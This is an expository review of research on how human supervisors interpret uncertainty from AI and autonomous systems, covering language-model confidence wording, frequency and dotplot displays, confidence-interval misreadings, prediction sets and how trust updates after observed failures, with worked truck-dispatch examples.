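Language models usually answer in free prose, with no agreed vocabulary for confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can judge an answer from that prose. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, or to the word "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

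The model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance, so very little of the information in the model's confidence reached them. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the model's and, for the multiple-choice questions, mostly too high.

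In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the hedge. Readers were more confident when the model said it was more sure, and also when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them judge which answers were correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

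The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They used two cut-offs to assign "not sure" to low confidence, "somewhat sure" to medium and "sure" to high, and kept only the ratings in which the participant had happened to see the matching version. Both calibration and discrimination improved in this subset. However, this only simulates a well-worded model, because no participant used one throughout. People who did might learn to give its hedges more weight, or might stop reading them.

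Participants were better at judging the model's answers when the wording matched, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, given after reading the model's, were no more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's would have been right 39% of the time. A supervisor who can order a test, ask a colleague or decline the job has better options than guessing, so an honest statement of uncertainty should be more useful to them.

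All three models are now old, and the researchers chose questions evenly across the range of the models' internal confidence, which made an unusually large share of them hard. The models got only 50% to 63% of the answers right, so the gap could be smaller in everyday use. The effect of length may well persist, because it depends on readers rather than models. A coding agent's detailed written summary of a patch could therefore raise a supervisor's confidence without containing any evidence that the patch works.

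### Counts and icons

A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count of cases, such as "8 of 10 such missions". The word "such" points to the reference class, and the count makes it easier to combine an error rate with the number of cases in which that error is possible. For example, a monitor might miss 2% of faults and give a false alarm in 5% of fault-free hours, on a machine that has a fault in one hour out of a hundred. Out of 10,000 hours, 100 have a fault, and the monitor catches 98 of them. It also gives false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 fault-free hours, so 98 of its 593 alarms, or about one in six, are real. A supervisor who knew only that the monitor catches 98% of faults could easily expect most alarms to be real.

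People can mistake a count for a track record, a drawback that percentages avoid. If the truck has completed 8 of 10 real missions, the 95% Wilson interval for its long-run success rate runs from 49% to 94%. If "8 of 10" summarises 10,000 simulated runs, the sampling error is tiny and the main doubt concerns the model. The display should state whether a count comes from real missions or simulated runs.

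An icon array shows the count as a picture, such as a grid of 100 small trucks with the successful ones in one colour. More colours can separate different outcomes. For the delivery with a 50% chance of arriving on time, 30% of arriving late, 15% of returning undelivered and 5% of losing the truck, the grid would contain 50, 30, 15 and 5 trucks in four colours. The supervisor can see the five lost trucks, whereas a report of "80% delivered" would not distinguish them from the undelivered returns. The caption still has to explain that each icon is a possible trip, since a reader could otherwise mistake the icons for parcels or trucks in a fleet.

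### Quantile dotplots

Designers must define success, such as arriving by a deadline, before they can colour the icons in an icon array. Supervisors often want to know how the chance of arriving on time changes with the deadline. A quantile dotplot shows this by placing a small number of equally likely outcomes along a scale.

To build one with 20 dots from 10,000 simulated trips, the program sorts the travel times from shortest to longest. It takes the 250th, the 750th, the 1,250th and so on up to the 9,750th, and draws a dot at each of those times, stacking dots that would overlap. Each dot stands for a 5% chance. If travel times have a bell-shaped spread with an average of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, the earliest dot is at about 40 minutes and the latest at about 80. Nineteen dots lie below 75 minutes, so the chance of meeting a deadline of that length is about 95%, compared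 with an exact figure of 93%. For a 70-minute deadline, the supervisor counts 17 dots, or 85%, and the exact figure is 84%.

Choosing trips at evenly spaced ranks keeps the picture the same each time the supervisor opens it. If the program drew 20 trips at random instead, the number of dots below 75 minutes would vary by about one either way each time.

Supervisors can also apply the threshold rule by counting dots. The truck should go if at least 8 of the 20 dots meet the deadline when a failed trip loses 1 point, or at least 18 when it loses 10. Twenty dots may be too coarse near a threshold. Using 50 or 100 gives finer steps, but they take longer to count.

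*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design for a phone app that predicts bus arrivals, and compared it with density plots, smooth curves whose height indicates how likely each arrival time is. The dots slightly reduced the variance in people's probability estimates, by a factor of about 1.15. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested decisions instead of estimates. Participants chose when to catch a bus, with payoffs for choosing well. With 50-dot plots, their choices had 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than with a single predicted time, and were more consistent. Plots of the cumulative probability, a rising curve that gives the chance of arrival by each time, worked nearly as well. Text did worse, and its effect depended on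 which probability the message gave.

A bus passenger is in a similar position to a supervisor deciding whether to dispatch a truck before a deadline, but not to one watching several vehicles at once. The bus experiments don't show that a supervisor in a control room would have time to count dots.

### Hypothetical outcome plots

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation that shows one randomly chosen possible result for perhaps half a second, then replaces it with another random one. For the truck, each frame would show one arrival time, and the viewer would judge how likely a late arrival is from how often late arrivals appear.

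The method is slow for a single probability. If the true chance is 80%, the share of successes in 20 frames typically differs from it by about 9 percentage points, and at half a second each those frames take 10 seconds. Reducing the typical error to 4 points takes 100 frames, or 50 seconds, even if the viewer counts perfectly. Rare events may never appear. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, there is an 82% chance that 20 frames won't include it.

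Animation is more useful for comparing results that depend on the same conditions. Suppose truck A takes 60 minutes on average and truck B takes 65, both with a standard deviation of 10. If their delays are unrelated, A arrives first 64% of the time. If they use the same road and bad traffic delays them together (a correlation of 0.9), A arrives first 87% of the time. Separate dotplots of each truck's times would not change between the two cases. An animation that draws both arrivals from the same simulated trip shows the difference, because the viewer only has to notice which truck is ahead in each frame.

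Experimental results match this reasoning. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) compared the animations with error bars and violin plots, which are mirrored density curves. Viewers judged two or three quantities together much more accurately with the animations. For most questions about a single quantity, they were about equally accurate with all three formats.

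*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested intervals, densities, quantile dotplots and animated outcomes. The designs that led to the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions, which is a reason not to rank formats by accuracy alone. Many people also changed how they read a chart partway through.

### Choosing a format

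*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, a US Army report (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), bases the choice of display on how much detail the supervisor needs and how quickly they must respond. The drawbacks below follow from how each format works.

| Format | Best use | Time to read | Screen space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage with its event and reference class | Comparing a forecast with a known threshold | A few seconds | One line |
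| Phrase with its range beside it | Sorting many reports quickly when exact figures aren't available | A few seconds | A few words |
| Natural frequency | Combining an error rate with how common the problem is | Long enough to follow two or three counts | One to three lines |
| Icon array | Showing several kinds of outcome, including uncommon losses | A glance for the proportions, longer for exact counts | A grid of up to 100 icons |
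| Quantile dotplot | Checking different deadlines or fuel limits | Time to count up to 20 dots | A small chart with a scale |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | Comparing plans that share the same risks | Ten seconds or more of uninterrupted watching | One chart, which must keep moving |

A supervisor of a single truck, with an hour to plan, can use any of these formats. When a dozen vehicles share one screen, there may be room for only one line each, and a designer might show the dotplots only after a click. The experiment by Wintle and colleagues suggests that many supervisors would never open them. The visible line should therefore include the figure the decision depends on and the event it refers to, as in "78% of trips like this arrive by 15:00".

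## How people read confidence intervals and ranges

A supervisor can misread a range in more ways than a single probability. "55 to 65 minutes" could describe a truck's average trip or its next one, and the supervisor must also judge which times within the range are more likely. Even scientists who use confidence intervals in their own work often misstate what the intervals mean.

### What trained readers say about an interval

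Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, surveyed 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. The first-year students had not yet studied statistical inference. Everyone read that a professor's experiment had given a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and marked six statements about it as true or false. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false.

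| Statement, in brief | First-year students who agreed | Master's students who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The true mean equals 0 with less than 5% probability | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true mean equals 0 is likely to be incorrect | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
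| We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| If the experiment were repeated, the true mean would be between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 79% | 58% |

On average, first-year students and researchers each agreed with 3.5 of the six statements, and master's students agreed with 3.2. Only three of the 118 researchers in the analysis rejected all six, and those who rated their statistical experience highly did no better than the rest.

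The fourth statement is that there is "a 95% probability that the true mean lies between" the two ends of the interval. In confidence interval theory, the true mean is a fixed number that is either in this range or not, and 95% is only how often the procedure would produce an interval containing it. Readers who treat 95% as the probability for one particular interval ignore anything else they know about the mean.

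Suppose, in an invented example, that one in twenty trucks is a better truck that succeeds on 90% of its missions in the long run, and the other nineteen are ordinary trucks that succeed on 65%. One truck succeeds on 18 of its first 20 missions, so the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 70% to 97%. Only the better trucks have a long-run rate in that range. A better truck has a 28.5% chance of exactly 18 successes and an ordinary truck has only a 1% chance, but ordinary trucks are nineteen times as common. The probability that the interval contains this truck's long-run rate is therefore about 60%, not 95%.

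### Whether the survey measured misunderstanding

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the survey's design could have produced this result. Because every statement was supposed to be false, every "true" counted as a misconception. The survey had no "I don't know" option, so students who had never heard of confidence intervals had to guess.

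They also dispute that all six statements are false. A true mean is almost never exactly 0, so the hypothesis that it is 0 is likely to be incorrect whatever the interval. The fourth statement is also defensible in one sense, because the procedure produces claims of the form "the mean is between A and B", 95% of these claims are true, and the professor's claim is one of them. They compare an interval to a scratch card that nobody can scratch. In *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals* (2014), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one critic defended the fifth statement, arguing that the procedure's long-run success rate is exactly what "confidence" means.

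Hoekstra's team had already answered a similar objection from two other psychologists, Miller and Ulrich. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) accept in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that the alternative readings are correct, but say these only restate the definition and give a reader no information about where the mean is. They also found no sign in the data that respondents had those readings in mind.

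García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana then repeated the survey with 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Madrid, adding two statements they considered correct. The first-year students agreed with the original and added statements at about the same rate, roughly 65%, which suggests they were guessing. The master's students were somewhat more likely to accept the added statements. Afterwards, 144 of them marked any answers they would rather have skipped, and only 15 left all eight unmarked.

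Leaving out the marked answers raised agreement with both the supposedly false statements and the added ones. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana suggest that knowledgeable students read the ambiguous statements in their correct sense, but confusion could explain the same pattern. One of the added statements gives a 0.95 probability to the claim that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reject this statement for the same reason they reject the original fourth statement.

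Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of statistical understanding, about 12 of which covered confidence intervals. In two Chinese surveys that used Hoekstra's statements, roughly nine in ten participants accepted at least one. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six statements would accept at least one 98% of the time, so the surveys are better evidence that few people can recognise the formal definition than that people share any particular wrong belief.

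*Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (Belia, Fidler and colleagues, 2005) avoided the wording problem with a more practical test. It asked 473 researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience or medicine to adjust a chart showing two means with error bars. They moved the means until they judged the difference just statistically significant, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur only 5% of the time if the true means were equal. Many seriously misunderstood how the bars relate to significance and did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars.

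When two means are just far enough apart to differ significantly, their 95% confidence intervals overlap but their standard error bars do not. For two independent means with the same standard error, the difference becomes significant at 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its mean, so at that distance the intervals overlap by 1.15 standard errors. Bars that show one standard error would have a gap of 0.77 standard errors between them. A supervisor who uses "no overlap" as the test for choosing between two planners would therefore be too strict with 95% intervals and too lenient with standard error bars.

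The researchers also missed that it matters whether the two means came from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same people. The same problem arises when engineers test two planners on the same 20 routes. If one planner is about three minutes faster on every route, it is clearly better, even though travel times vary so much between routes that the two intervals overlap almost completely.

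### When the textbook error matters to a supervisor

Supervisors often read a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value, and this error often makes little difference. If they know only the truck's record, the interval is nearly the same as a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior, which does support that reading. The error matters when they know something the calculation leaves out, such as how rare good trucks of that model are. A more basic and much bigger problem is that a supervisor about to dispatch a truck usually needs a range for the next trip, not for the long-run average.

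For the truck whose 20 recorded trips averaged 60 minutes, the next trip has only about a 35% chance of falling within the 95% confidence interval of 55 to 65 minutes. After 2,000 trips, that chance drops to about 3.5%, because more data narrow the interval while single trips vary as much as before.

A 95% confidence interval covers only about 83% of future averages, although Lytsy and colleagues describe surveys in which researchers expected it to cover 95%. The repeat average varies as much as the original one did, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2 times the standard error. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the original average, which is 1.39 times the standard deviation of the gap, and a bell-shaped distribution has about 83% of its values within that distance of its centre.

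### Paying for an average improvement

Hofman and colleagues measured how this confusion affects a decision. They told 2,351 people in the United States that they were about to slide a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied by about 15 metres either way, so the special boulder raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%. That increase was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cared only about average winnings.

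Some participants saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for each boulder's average, based on 1,000 slides. Others saw 95% prediction intervals for single slides. People who saw the confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average and expected to win 86% of the time. Those who saw the prediction intervals offered 50 and expected to win 67% of the time.

Both charts contained enough information to work out the answer, but readers who saw confidence intervals had to multiply the intervals' width by the square root of 1,000, about 32, to find the range for a single slide. The confidence intervals extended about 1 metre each way and were clearly separate, while the bars showing the range for a single slide extended 30 metres and overlapped almost completely.

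Adding a written description of both kinds of interval to each caption narrowed the difference only slightly, with average offers of 72 and 54. In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues changed the chart instead. One version kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of single slides. Another was a hypothetical outcome plot, which showed one random pair of slides after another.

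| Chart | Average offer in Ice Dollars |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 |
| Confidence intervals on a stretched axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animated single outcomes | 49 |

Participants also drew the distribution of slides they expected. All groups placed the averages about right. The true standard deviation was 15.3 metres, but participants who had seen confidence intervals drew distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, while the others drew about 17.5. Confidence intervals also made the improvement harder to see when the special boulder was much better, winning 76% of the time. Those readers' estimates of their chance of winning rose by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for readers of the other two formats.

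Even people who saw prediction intervals offered almost three times what the weaker boulder was worth. The money was imaginary and participants received a flat fee, which may have encouraged high offers. But these conditions would not explain the differences between charts, because Hofman and colleagues assigned the charts at random. A supervisor deciding whether to pay for a faster route on one urgent delivery faces much the same choice. A chart of average travel times would probably make the faster route look too reliable.

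### What readers imagine inside the range

A reader who knows that a range applies to the next trip still has to judge how the probability is spread within it. Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018), in *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, asked 101 students, most of them postgraduates, to rate how likely points inside and outside a confidence interval were to match the true mean. The correct ratings form a bell curve. At either end of a 95% interval, the likelihood is about one seventh of its value at the centre and does not change suddenly.

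For a 95% interval, 15% of the students gave ratings that closely matched this curve, and another 12% described a gradual decline. 19% rated all points inside the interval as equally likely and all points outside it as equally unlikely. Another 16% also rated all points inside as equally likely, but their ratings dropped at the limit and kept falling beyond it. Nearly half the students described different shapes for a 50% interval and a 95% one, so many may have had no settled idea of how likelihood varies across an interval.

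Treating every value in an interval as equally likely can change a decision. The truck's 95% prediction interval for its next trip is 39 to 81 minutes. A supervisor who spreads the 95% evenly over that range would estimate an 84% chance of meeting the 75-minute limit, but the bell-shaped distribution gives about 92%. If a failed trip loses 10 points, the truck should go when its chance of success is above 88.6%, so this supervisor would wrongly hold it back.

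Kalinowski and colleagues suggest drawing a "cat's eye", a shape that is widest at the centre of the interval and narrows towards its ends. When 24 of the students tried a short interactive lesson that used the drawing, their intuitions improved. This is encouraging, but the group was small and was interviewed during the lesson itself. If the deadline is known, the simplest solution is to print the probability of meeting it. Quantile dotplots let supervisors read off that probability for any deadline.

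The confidence level can also confuse people. Kalinowski and colleagues cite a study in which 73% of first-year undergraduates thought a higher confidence level gives a shorter interval for the same data. A supervisor who believed this and switched a display from 90% to 99% confidence would see the range widen and might conclude that the forecast had become worse.

### Errors caused by the drawing

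People sometimes mistake a drawn range for a physical object. American hurricane maps show a cone that widens along the storm's predicted path. The cone marks where the storm's centre will probably go, and it widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. It doesn't show the size of the storm, whose winds and rain can extend far outside it. In *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations*, Ruginski, Boone and colleagues (2016) compared several versions of the cone with other displays, and found that people who saw a cone tended to believe that the storm would grow. This belief was less common among people who saw a set of possible tracks.

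Supervisors could make the same mistake with a map of where a drone might be in ten minutes. If the display draws a growing disc around the predicted position, a supervisor could take the disc for the area the drone's camera will cover. Several possible paths would be harder to mistake for the camera's view, though people can give too much weight to places that happen to be on one of the paths.

Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found a similar error with temperature forecasts in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*. Each forecast gave a range for a single temperature, such as the daytime high. When a diagram accompanied the range, more than a third of participants took its two ends for the day's high and low, even with a key beside it. Joslyn and Savelli later named this the deterministic construal error, in which readers mistake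 uncertainty about one quantity for definite values of two. Similarly, a supervisor who sees "battery on arrival: 20–45%" could think the charge will start at 45% and fall to 20%.

Drawing an average as a solid bar rising from zero causes a subtler distortion. In Newman and Scholl (2012), *Bar graphs depicting averages are perceptually misinterpreted*, people judged values just inside the bar more likely than values the same distance beyond its end, although the two were equally likely. For a truck that takes 60 minutes on average, a bar from 0 to 60 would make a 50-minute trip seem more likely than a 70-minute one, so a supervisor would underestimate the risk of lateness. A dot with a line through it avoids the problem because it has no inside, and Hofman and colleagues left bars out of their charts for this reason.

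### Ranges that helped

Ranges can also improve decisions by people without statistical training. In Savelli and Joslyn's experiments, participants estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions such as issuing a freeze warning. Those who received a range with a stated probability were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than those who received a single temperature. They also expected a narrower spread of outcomes. People who see only one number know it could be wrong and assume their own margin of error, which can easily be too wide.

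Some evidence suggests that confidence intervals also help people interpret test results. Lytsy and colleagues describe research by Fidler in which 39% of Australian students took a statistically non-significant result to mean "no effect", but only 13% did when the same kind of result came with a confidence interval. An engineer who reads that a new planner showed "no significant difference" could similarly conclude that it is no better than the old one. An interval from 2 minutes slower to 12 minutes faster would show that the test was too small to tell.

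### Prediction sets in human trials

Conformal prediction sets, such as "on time or late", list more possible answers when a model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people classified items with a model's help. Those given conformal sets were more accurate than those given fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People can see from a short conformal set that the model is fairly certain, whereas a fixed-length list looks the same for easy and hard cases.

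The advantage depends on the task. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with a model's single best guess and with fixed-length lists of guesses. On easy images, people who saw the sets were equally or less accurate. The sets helped somewhat with images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

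Another design lets people choose only from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) found, in a study with 2,751 participants, that people did better under this restriction than when they could choose any answer. Those free to choose evidently rejected sets that contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer outside sets that lacked it. The finding may not carry over to a supervisor who has information that the machine lacks. If a gang has begun to ambush trucks and the model doesn't include ambushes, the supervisor needs to be able to choose an outcome outside the set.

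A later paper by Cresswell and colleagues, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025), found that giving people prediction sets could widen the gaps in their accuracy between groups of cases. Making the sets equally reliable for every group widened the gaps further, whereas making them similar in size helped. Suppose a truck's forecasts are poor in the mountains. Requiring 90% coverage there will produce larger sets, perhaps "on time, late or returned", which contain the true outcome more often but give the supervisor little to act on. People in all these trials chose labels for separate items, so the trials don't show how well a supervisor would use prediction sets while a task is running.

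### Whether a range lowers trust

Designers sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear admitting it will undermine trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as official statistics, either as a single figure or with a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in it and its source. A verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

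These were published facts, not a machine's forecasts, and nobody had to act on them. The results still give a designer little reason to replace "39 to 81 minutes" with a bare "60 minutes", or with "about 60 minutes, though this is uncertain". The verbal caveat would probably lower trust more than the range would, and it wouldn't tell the supervisor how much time to allow.

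## How people judge reliability from a track record or an error rate

A supervisor can learn how often an autonomous truck fails by reading its failure rate or by watching it work. Psychologists call these learning from description and learning from experience. The two can lead to different decisions about the same truck, because someone learning from experience usually sees only a few trips, often with few failures or none.

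Suppose a truck fails on 15% of its trips and a failed trip loses 10 points. Its 85% chance of success is below the 88.6% threshold, so a supervisor who reads the true rate keeps it in the depot. Now suppose many supervisors each watch ten trips instead and treat the failure rate they see as the true rate. About 20% of them see no failures and 35% see one. Both groups put the success rate at 90% or higher and send the truck, so more than half of the supervisors choose wrongly. If each watched 100 trips, about 16% would still choose wrongly.

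In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared people who read the odds with people who learned them by sampling outcomes for as long as they liked. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who sampled. Most people sampled only about 15 outcomes across the two options, so many rarely or never saw the large loss.

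### Stated and observed accuracy

Supervisors often have both a figure from the manufacturer's tests and their own memory of the machine at work. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how people combine the two. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some people read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions. Halfway through, they saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

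Before that screen appeared, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the others. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

Twenty cases probably shouldn't have weakened the effect of the stated accuracies so much, because those accuracies came from tests on 500 people. If the new cases resemble the old ones, a model that got 450 out of 500 right and then 16 out of 20 has an overall accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 90% before. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or lower on about 13% of runs of 20 cases. The best reason to give the short run more weight is a suspicion that the new cases differ from the old ones, which participants could reasonably have had.

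In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% in the first half. After a score of 100%, people who had been told the model was 90% accurate still followed it more often than those who had been told 60%. After a score of 55%, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect. It makes sense to discard a claim of 90% after that score, because a model with that accuracy would score 55% or less in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 20. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, both stated and observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model.

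Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals' trust changed after they saw the scores. The data were consistent with people comparing the model's score with their own and trusting the model more if it did better, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. Appropriate reliance requires a similar comparison.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily improve the team's results or people's reliance on the system.

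Stated reliability figures matter most where gaining experience is dangerous or slow. Some combat identification devices send a signal to a target and report a friend if a transponder replies. If nothing replies, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people identify targets in a simulation with aids of different reliability, and told half of them how reliable each aid was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. The sample was small, but the participants who weren't told had little other information for judging reliability.

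How a display shows an aid's reliability also affects how well people use the aid. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian defence project with three experiments on trust in combat identification aids. In the third, people told targets apart better when the display showed reliability with a graphic that visibly degraded. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability with the identification instead of showing the two separately.

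### How far one result should move a belief

Someone who starts with an estimate of a machine's success rate can update it after each result with a simple formula:

change = (result − current estimate) / (n₀ + t).

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, t is the number of results seen so far, including this one, and n₀ is the number of earlier results that the starting estimate counts as. Suppose a supervisor believes that a truck succeeds 95% of the time and gives that belief the weight of 20 trips. One failure should lower the estimate by 0.95/21, or about 4.5 percentage points, and one success should raise it by 0.05/21, or about 0.2 points. A failure should therefore change the estimate 19 times as much as a success, so a supervisor who reacts far more strongly to failures isn't necessarily overreacting.

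*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's beliefs with this formula. Its 240 participants worked with an AI assistant whose answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

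To find n₀ for each person, the researchers asked at the start of a task what the person would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Beliefs then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. For example, someone who starts at 70% with an n₀ of 10 and sees three correct answers out of ten should end at 50%. Moving half as far would leave them at about 60%, twice the AI's actual accuracy in the grammar task.

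Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next. A person whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a system good at one kind of work may well be good at another, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set each accuracy separately. But carryover is risky for a supervisor who uses one agent for many jobs. People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often, so a good record with emails could lead a supervisor to hand over a database too readily.

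### Visible errors and their timing

Trust can fall sharply when people see an automated aid make errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and judged whether they contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Those who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust. An engineer who explains that dust caused a truck's last failure should therefore also say how often dust causes failures.

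Yin and colleagues describe similar findings. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicted better than humans. Yu and colleagues found that people correctly perceived the accuracy of a simulated factory inspection system and that their trust settled at a level that matched it, although failures affected trust more than successes did.

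These results may differ from the slow updating in the scripted AI experiment partly because Biswas and colleagues asked for a probability after every answer, which made each success as visible as each failure. Someone watching an aid operate may notice only its failures. A supervisor can therefore underestimate the failure rate before seeing a failure and overestimate it just afterwards.

Two trucks with the same number of failures can also leave different impressions, depending on when they failed. Sanchez points out in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that researchers studying reliability had mostly looked at error rates and almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time. Suppose a supervisor's trust starts at 80% and, after each trip, moves a tenth of the way towards 100% for a success or towards 0% for a failure. Over 20 trips with three failures,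 trust ends at about 93% if the failures come first and 70% if they come last. This rule gives recent trips more weight, which makes sense if the truck might be developing a fault, but not if nothing about it has changed.

Desai and colleagues tested how the timing of drops in a robot's reliability affects people who can drive it themselves or let it drive. In *Effects of Changing Reliability on Trust of Robot Systems* (2012), they lowered the robot's reliability at different points in a run, which changed people's trust and how often and when they switched between driving and letting the robot drive. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), people reported their trust while the robot was moving. Early failures reduced trust, but questionnaires at the end of the run did not show this loss. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's performance.

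People differ in how their trust responds. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants set how widely the robots spread out. A wider formation searched faster but detected survivors less well. Participants also did subtraction problems and reported rises and falls in their trust at least every 45 seconds.

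The researchers built a model that updates trust from its previous level and from performance, which they defined as the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far. The model has separate coefficients for above-average and below-average performance, so trust can fall faster than it rises. They then sorted participants into three groups:

| Group | Pattern of trust | Share of participants |
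|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | Rises and falls at similar speeds | 59% |
| Pessimistic | Quick to lose, slow to gain | 33% |
| Optimistic | Quick to gain, slow to lose | 8% |

The optimistic group had only four people (8%). The number of groups was also partly a practical choice, since a fourth would have left one group with a single person. In the fitted model for the pessimistic group, better performance slightly lowers trust, which suggests that the grouping is still rough. Even so, when Williams and colleagues predicted trust in a second session, the largest errors were smaller with the group models than with one model for everybody. Designers should be wary of assuming that all supervisors will react to a failure in the same way.

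### What one accuracy figure hides

Watching a system for a long time gives a better estimate of its overall accuracy, but that figure can still be misleading. Like the fault monitor described earlier, an alarm that detects 95% of real faults and sounds falsely in 5% of fault-free hours gives mostly false alarms where faults are rare. If 1% of hours have a fault, it gives 95 real alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 hours, so only about 16% of its alarms are real.

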